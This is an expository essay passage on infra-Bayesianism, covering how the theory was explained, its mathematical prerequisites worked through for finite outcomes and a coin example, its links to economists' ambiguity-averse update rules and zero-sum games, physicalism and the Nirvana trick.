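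### The textbook, the hire and Gelb's series

Appel planned to write a new explanation himself. In a review under the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa, he announced a "living textbook" that would start from scratch and grow as new results came in. A reader preparing a curriculum asked whether any of it was public. Diffractor pointed them to the exercises, which were still unpublished, as "the textbook's exercise section". He warned that they offered little motivation, just as a functional analysis textbook assumes its readers already want to learn the subject.

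In *Infrabayesianism*, a message on a discussion board for category theorists, Rogers (2022) passed on Demski's advertisement as a chance to create a textbook and exercises for a framework that only a few people could understand. The textbook does not seem to have appeared, and the founders now recommend Gelb's series instead.

That series may also have resulted from Demski's search. Someone confirmed under his advertisement that a person had been hired, but did not name them. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb writes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski worked, first commissioned her series, and that she continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. This is consistent with Gelb being the person hired but does not establish it. The series may also be the more readable version that Matolcsi advised newcomers to wait for.

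Gelb teaches the ordinary theory before the new one. Part one of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* motivates the new theory with the coin flips and the bets against Omega. Part two summarises standard reinforcement learning without infra-Bayesian tools. Part three goes through the same concepts again with credal sets, and part four does this for a standard model of step-by-step decisions. Readers therefore meet most of the new terms as changes to something they learned a few pages earlier.

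| Ordinary concept | Infra-Bayesian counterpart |
|---|---|
| Environment: one distribution over histories for each policy | Crisp causal law: a credal set over histories for each policy |
| Choose the policy with the lowest expected loss | Choose the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss |
| Regret | Infra-regret |
| Learnability | Infra-Bayes learnability |
| Markov decision process: fixed probabilities for the next state | Crisp supra-MDP: a credal set of such probabilities |

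The last row also gives a practical reason for using sets. Suppose a robot has a 0.7 chance of getting through a door from the far corner of a room and a 0.9 chance from beside the door. If it treats the whole room as a single state, the chance is somewhere from 0.7 to 0.9. A plan based on the worst case then has a guarantee that holds wherever the robot is in the room. Gelb shows that an agent can ignore detail in this way and still have a guarantee for the full problem. The credal set here comes from a simplification that an engineer might well want to make, and it doesn't require a hostile Murphy.

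Gelb stays with credal sets until part five "for mathematical simplicity". She then introduces supracontributions, which she needs for Newcomb's problem, blackmail and counterfactual mugging. Her outline leaves out physicalism and a-measures. Omissions account for only part of the improvement. In the *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability*, she returns to a result from the 2020 proof posts and explains the ideas in more detail than Appel did, although her proofs are much shorter in total.

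She also had advantages that the other explainers lacked. The makers of the 2022 videos thank her, so she had been involved with the theory for years before her series came out. Kosoy commented on her drafts and supplied mathematical examples, and two other people helped with the writing. Since she changed the order, the terms and the mathematical objects all at once, readers cannot tell from her series which change helped most.

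One reader called the first part the best explanation they had seen. A reader of part two noticed that a probability distribution, as Gelb had defined it, did not add up to 1, and someone else corrected a statement about a measure of distance. In the comments on part three, a discussion of open sets led a reader to work out their own counterexample. The sequences that contain a 1 somewhere form an open set, but not one of the basic open sets from which the others are built. This is ordinary topology, and even the recommended introduction requires it.

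Another reader had gone through the first two parts and expected credal sets to enter the definition of regret differently. They proposed an alternative, and someone replied that it did not address non-realizability, the problem the theory exists to solve. This reader had misunderstood something important, but they could state their version precisely enough for someone to say what was wrong with it. The person who tried the 2020 posts and guessed at Bayesian agents inside a Bayesian model could not tell what kind of object an inframeasure was. The two readers may have had very different training, and neither said how much mathematics they knew.

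## How much of the difficulty belongs to the mathematics

Some of the mathematics remains even in Gelb's rewrite for newcomers, which still required readers to learn about open sets. Abram Demski had listed four main branches of mathematics that applicants would need, with reinforcement learning theory as a bonus. In the first technical post, Appel assumed readers knew topology and linear algebra, and explained the functional analysis as he went. One way to find out how much of this mathematics the ideas need is to consider a case with finitely many outcomes, such as a coin toss.

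### The prerequisites with finitely many outcomes

| Subject | Where the 2020 posts use it | What remains with finitely many outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Measure theory | Signed measures and integrals | Lists of numbers and weighted sums |
| Functional analysis | Matching measures with rules for valuing payoffs | Linear algebra |
| Topology | Convergence, continuous payoffs, events to update on | Closed and bounded regions of ordinary space |
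| Convex analysis | Minimal points, upper completion, duality | All of it, but in a form one can draw |
| Reinforcement learning theory | Policies, regret, learnability | The same ideas, with fewer policies to compare |

When there are finitely many outcomes, measure theory reduces to arithmetic. With three outcomes, for example, a measure is three numbers and an integral is a weighted sum. Splitting a signed measure into positive and negative parts requires a theorem in general, but here it only requires sorting three numbers by sign.

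When there are finitely many outcomes, most of the functional analysis turns into linear algebra. Appel relies on a theorem that matches measures with linear rules for valuing continuous payoff functions. With three outcomes, a linear rule multiplies each payoff by a weight and adds the results, and those weights are the measure. Appel also uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to prove that every member of a closed set lies above a minimal point. In the finite case, one can find such a point by choosing, from the members at or below the given one, a member that is worth least when every outcome pays one half.

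Infra-Bayesianism uses topology partly to handle non-realizability. Suppose an outcome is a number between 0 and 1, and consider a sequence of distributions that are certain of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, and so on. If two distributions are close only when they give every event nearly the same probability, the sequence never gets closer to the distribution that is certain of 1. Appel uses a looser notion, weak convergence, under which it does. Weak convergence also treats two hypotheses as close if they agree for a very long time before they diverge, so a learner can do well with a hypothesis that is only nearly right. The two notions of closeness agree when there are finitely many outcomes.

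In the general theory, only continuous payoffs have expectations. A bet that pays 1 if the number is at least one half, and 0 otherwise, jumps at one half, so the agent can't update directly on that event. Appel gets around this with observations whose probability varies smoothly from one outcome to the next. The general theory also needs a continuity condition that Appel could not motivate when he introduced it. Later in the post he explains that a sequence of infradistributions that get ever closer together should converge to another infradistribution. With finitely many outcomes, every payoff function is continuous, so the problem with updating doesn't arise, and the continuity condition holds automatically.

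Convex analysis is the only subject on the list that the definition of an infradistribution requires even when there are few outcomes. Reinforcement learning first appears in the second technical post, because the definition doesn't involve policies or rewards over time.

### Duality for a coin

"Legendre–Fenchel duality" sounds like the most advanced idea in the first technical post, but two outcomes are enough to explain it. It is the theorem that a set of measures and a rule for valuing payoffs can describe the same object. Take the coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet that pays *x* on heads and *y* on tails has the guaranteed value

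$$h(x,y)=\min(0.4x+0.6y,\ 0.6x+0.4y)$$

We can derive the rule from the set. Only the two endpoints appear in the rule because the average payoff changes at a constant rate between them.

Someone who knows the rule but not the set can still work out which chances of heads belong to it. A chance *p* belongs if no bet has a guarantee above its average payoff under *p*, so each bet can rule out some values of *p*.

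| Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Guaranteed value | Average payoff under *p* | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | *p* | *p* is at least 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 − *p* | *p* is at most 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.5*p* | *p* is at least 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

The first two bets are enough to recover the whole interval.

The full theorem also recovers the value *b* carried forward from branches that did not occur. A pair (*m*, *b*) belongs to the infradistribution exactly when

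$$b\ \ge\ \max_f\big(h(f)-m(f)\big)$$

where *f* runs over all payoffs between 0 and 1. In other words, *b* must cover the largest amount by which *m* falls short of a guarantee. For a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads, the largest shortfall is 0.1, which occurs for the bet on heads. That coin therefore belongs to the completed set if it comes with *b* = 0.1 or more. Finding the largest shortfall is, apart from some changes of sign, the Legendre–Fenchel transformation.

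The rule *h* is concave but not linear, because an even mixture of the bets on heads and tails is worth 0.5, while each bet alone is worth only 0.4. Appel considers this the only difference between an infradistribution and a probability distribution, and the main reason so much of probability theory has a counterpart for infradistributions.

The theorem also makes the proofs easier. Appel shows, for example, that averaging several hypotheses and then relabelling the outcomes gives the same result as relabelling first. Proving this with sets would require checking every condition in the definition, but with rules it takes a couple of lines. But the post only reaches duality in its fourth and fifth theorems, after the reader has worked through all the conditions on sets. The mathematics doesn't require that order, and the 2022 exercises start from curves instead.

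### What infinite histories bring back

An agent that may act forever has infinitely many possible histories. Suppose it watches a string of bits and receives 1/2 if the first bit is a 1, another 1/4 if the second is, another 1/8 if the third is, and so on. Its hypothesis is that the string contains at least one 1. If strings have three bits, the worst possibility is 001, which is worth 1/8. If strings never end, the first 1 can always come later, so there is no worst string for Murphy to pick, and the guarantee is 0 even though every string containing a 1 is worth more.

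Closing the set provides one, because it adds the string of all zeros, which the other strings approach. But any finite beginning can still be followed by a 1, so the closed convex set contains every distribution over strings. The hypothesis that a 1 will eventually appear therefore no longer rules anything out. That is reasonable for this agent, because a 1 that could come arbitrarily late guarantees it nothing, but readers need some understanding of limits to see why it happens.

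In a compact space, every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. The space of infinite bit strings is compact, but the set of whole numbers isn't, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, ... converges to a whole number. Compactness and continuity together guarantee that a best or worst case exists.

Much of the theory still doesn't need infinite histories. Aryal and colleagues built their agent for small problems, and a bound on regret over a fixed number of rounds involves only histories of that length. Updating is also simpler in practice than in the general definition, because an agent has seen only a finite history, and the payoff that separates the futures compatible with that history from all others is continuous. Limits are unavoidable in claims that an agent eventually learns, or that a best policy exists for an unlimited future. Kosoy wants to prove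 such claims, so the theory needs this mathematics, but newcomers can learn what an infradistribution is without it.

### The economists' update rule

The update rule also exists in a quite different style, because economists had studied sets of distributions long before 2020. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions must act as if using a convex set of distributions and the maximin rule. Their new condition was that someone who prefers one bet to another must still prefer it when both are mixed in the same way with a sure payment. Mixing both with a third bet may reverse the preference, because the third bet can hedge one of them, as a bet on tails hedges a bet on heads.

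Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper on updating is 17 pages long in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) explains its central idea in a paragraph. Suppose someone has learned that an event *E* happened and must choose between two bets. They pick a payoff *g*, imagine that both bets would have paid *g* if *E* had not happened, and choose the bet they would have chosen before learning about *E*. The choice of *g* makes no difference to a Bayesian's decision, but it can change the decision of someone who plans for the worst case.

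Appel's rule makes the same comparison and then rescales the values. If *f*ₑ*g* stands for the payoff *f* when *E* happens and *g* when it does not, the updated value of *f* is

$$\frac{h(f_E g)-h(0_E g)}{h(1_E g)-h(0_E g)}$$

With finitely many outcomes, the infra-Bayesian update takes three minimums and a division. Suppose a light comes on with probability 0.5 under one distribution and 0.01 under another. When it is on, a ball is red with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The light comes on, and the agent can either take a guaranteed 0.5 or bet on red to win 1.

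| Method | Value of betting on red | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine the best payoff, 1, had the light stayed off | 0.8 | Bet |
| Imagine the worst payoff, 0, had the light stayed off | 0.2 | Take the sure 0.5 |
| Update each distribution by Bayes' rule, then take the worst | 0.2 | Take the sure 0.5 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured imagining the best payoff. Pires explains that they thought this suited a pessimist, who is disappointed that *E* happened. In the example, the agent then values the bet as if only the first distribution existed, the one that made the light more likely.

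Pires defends the method in the last row, arguing that a cautious person should discard a distribution only if sure it is wrong. She concedes that the rule can seem extreme, since it keeps distributions that gave what happened a tiny probability. She derives the rule from a consistency axiom. Once the light is on, her agent values the bet on red at 0.2. Suppose that before anything happened, someone had offered the agent that bet with a payment of 0.2 if the light stayed off. The axiom requires the agent to value this package at 0.2 too, and it does.

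In Diffractor and Vanessa's coin example, both environments give heads the same chance, so Pires's rule leaves the agent indifferent between saying "heads" and saying "tails", the result they reject. Imagining the best payoff also leaves the agent indifferent, because it adds 0.5 in both environments and each word then guarantees 0.5. The agent keeps to its plan only if *g* is what it would actually have received on tails. One of the founders was therefore right that the rule already existed, in the sense that the 1993 paper contains the whole family of rules, but the paper's preferred rule isn't the one infra-Bayesianism needs.

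These economists' papers are shorter and need less topology. Pires works mainly with payoffs that take finitely many values, and her proofs need no limits of measures. But she has her own vocabulary of acts, lotteries and null events, and she states nine axioms before her first result. Someone who gave up on sa-measures might well give up on these too. Pires also disagrees with Kosoy and Appel about what a good update should achieve. She insists that preferences after *E* must not depend on what would have happened otherwise, while they insist on keeping to the advance plan. No agent can do both in the coin example, and a newcomer has to understand that conflict whatever the notation.

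### The zero-sum game

*$500 Bounty/Contest* presents the theory as a standard game between an agent and an adversary, Murphy. The game covers the maximin rule and convexity. It can also handle averaging across hypotheses by having chance draw a hypothesis from the agent's prior before Murphy chooses among the distributions that hypothesis allows.

However, it matters who moves first. In the coin example, an agent that can't randomise guarantees itself 0.5, because Murphy chooses the environment after seeing its plan. If Murphy had to commit first to an even mixture of COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the same agent could average 0.625 by always saying "tails". The minimax theorem makes the order irrelevant, but only when both sides can randomise. Diffractor and Vanessa deliberately leave out randomised policies, partly because an agent's random number generator might be biased, insecure or missing,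 and partly because infinite Nirvana rewards don't work with them. A translator would have to account for this restriction before borrowing textbook results.

Game theory explains why the agent should not start afresh after seeing heads. Murphy's choice of environment is still hidden, so the rest of the game can't be solved separately. The natural approach is to work out a complete plan in advance. The infra-Bayesian update lets an agent reach the same decision without going back to the beginning, because *b* records what the agent needs from the other branch. Describing the problem as a game with an adversary does not by itself provide *b*.

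The translation would not remove the compactness conditions either. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Neither has a best strategy, even a randomised one, because either can always do better by naming larger numbers. Game theorists rule out such cases with much the same conditions that Appel uses. An introduction can reasonably leave these conditions out, as the bounty's author wanted, but the proofs still depend on them.

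The game's largest omission is an account of learning. It covers how an agent should play against the hypotheses it already has, but not how much the agent will lose while finding out which ones are true. In the replies to Demski, one of the founders reported early bounds for a family of bandit problems. The bounds on total regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, or with the logarithm of that number if the best option was better than the rest by a clear margin. The algorithm belonged to a standard family in which the learner acts on the most favourable estimate that the evidence still allows. The learner is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst within each one, and a description of the game that includes only a hostile Murphy leaves out this optimism.

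The two fields overlap even here. The same founder pointed to a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues on learning in zero-sum games, which can be read as a regret bound for an infra-Bayesian model of step-by-step decisions. The commenter who reported Kosoy's approval of the game-theoretic view also said that Kosoy had a result somewhere about the equivalence. That is second-hand, but it fits the mathematics. The idea of a game is a good introduction to the theory and would have saved some readers a lot of trouble, but it doesn't replace the update rule or the learning theory.

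### Physicalism

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is the strongest case for attributing the difficulty to the mathematics. Matolcsi described its objects as "fifth level power sets" and struggled to compute even a toy example after months of study and with Kosoy's help. A power set is the set of all subsets of a given set. Starting from a set with one member, the first power set has two members, the second has four, the third has 16 and the fourth has 65,536. The number of members in the fifth has almost 20,000 digits. Restricting the theory to finitely many outcomes therefore helps much less here than it did with the coin.

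The theory uses this nesting because its agent belongs to the universe it reasons about, so a hypothesis has to cover which computations the universe runs as well as what happens physically. Two programs that each answer yes or no, for example, have four combined answers. If the physical facts establish only that the first program answers yes, two of the four remain possible, and the theory represents this by the set of those two. There are sixteen possible sets of combined answers, counting the empty one. A hypothesis assigns probabilities to these sets together with the physical facts, and the theory represents Knightian uncertainty by a set of such hypotheses.

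Proving something about these sets doesn't require listing every member, and Matolcsi's count is informal. But better notation would not remove a level unless someone also found another way to express which programs the universe runs. Sa-measures can't be the cause of the difficulty either, because Kosoy's physicalism post already used essentially the same simple objects that Gelb uses for Newcomb's problem. A fully worked example could still help readers a great deal, though Matolcsi's trouble producing one suggests that a specialist would have to write it.

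### A theory published while it was changing

Some of the difficulty came from Kosoy and Appel not yet knowing the simplest form of their own theory in 2020, rather than from the subject itself or careless writing. The day after the first technical post went up, Appel added a note that he had just found out exactly what one of its conditions meant for the minimal points, "while trying to prove something else". He also rewrote the motivation for updating because the original was too complicated. In his later review of the introduction he wrote with Kosoy, he said he had kept finding clearer ways to see things.

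His example was the Nirvana trick, which he had come to see as a natural consequence of the mathematics rather than a hack. One can describe a predictor without the trick by listing the possible outcomes of each policy. For the hitchhiker, paying is then worth 0.396 and refusing 0.005, the same values as with a large Nirvana reward.

Nirvana helps convert such a list into ordinary environments, which respond only to what the agent does and make practical algorithms easier to design. The conversion creates one environment for each policy that the predictor might expect, and each environment needs an outcome for an agent that behaves differently. The original list contains no information about that case, so the conversion assigns it Nirvana, the highest possible reward. Under a worst-case rule, this makes no claim about the case, because Murphy will avoid that outcome whenever there is an alternative,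 though the reward can look like an arbitrary prize for defying the predictor.

The same account explains that the conversion works only when an agent that the predictor has misjudged has a good chance of reaching a situation where it can prove the prediction wrong. In Newcomb's problem it is certain to get there, in counterfactual mugging it has a 50% chance, and in the blackmail problem the chance is about 90%. The hitchhiker usually dies in the desert first, so the converted problem gives unreliable answers. The 2020 introduction said only that the trick "doesn't quite work" as stated but could be repaired.

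Kosoy and Appel had not yet found a simpler explanation when they published in 2020, whereas Gelb could start from settled definitions. But Gelb's simpler objects also represent less, so some of the complexity of the 2020 work was necessary for its generality and would not have gone away with time.

The reader who asked Demski for an article of 5 to 15 pages cited "Logical Induction" as a model. Logical induction treats probabilities for mathematical claims as market prices, and requires that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The full paper is long and technical, and Appel points out that "Logical Induction" also had to replace sharp events with continuous ones. But the same reader thought the paper's short version was enough to convey the main idea.

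A comparable account of infra-Bayesianism could have used finitely many outcomes, the rule *h*, the update formula and the coin example. These require only school algebra, so the mathematics did not prevent anyone from writing it. But there was less to explain about logical induction, because its guarantees, as Demski notes, are about prediction and not decisions. A short account of infra-Bayesianism would also have had to cover predictors and learning, and in 2020 the treatment of both was still being worked out.
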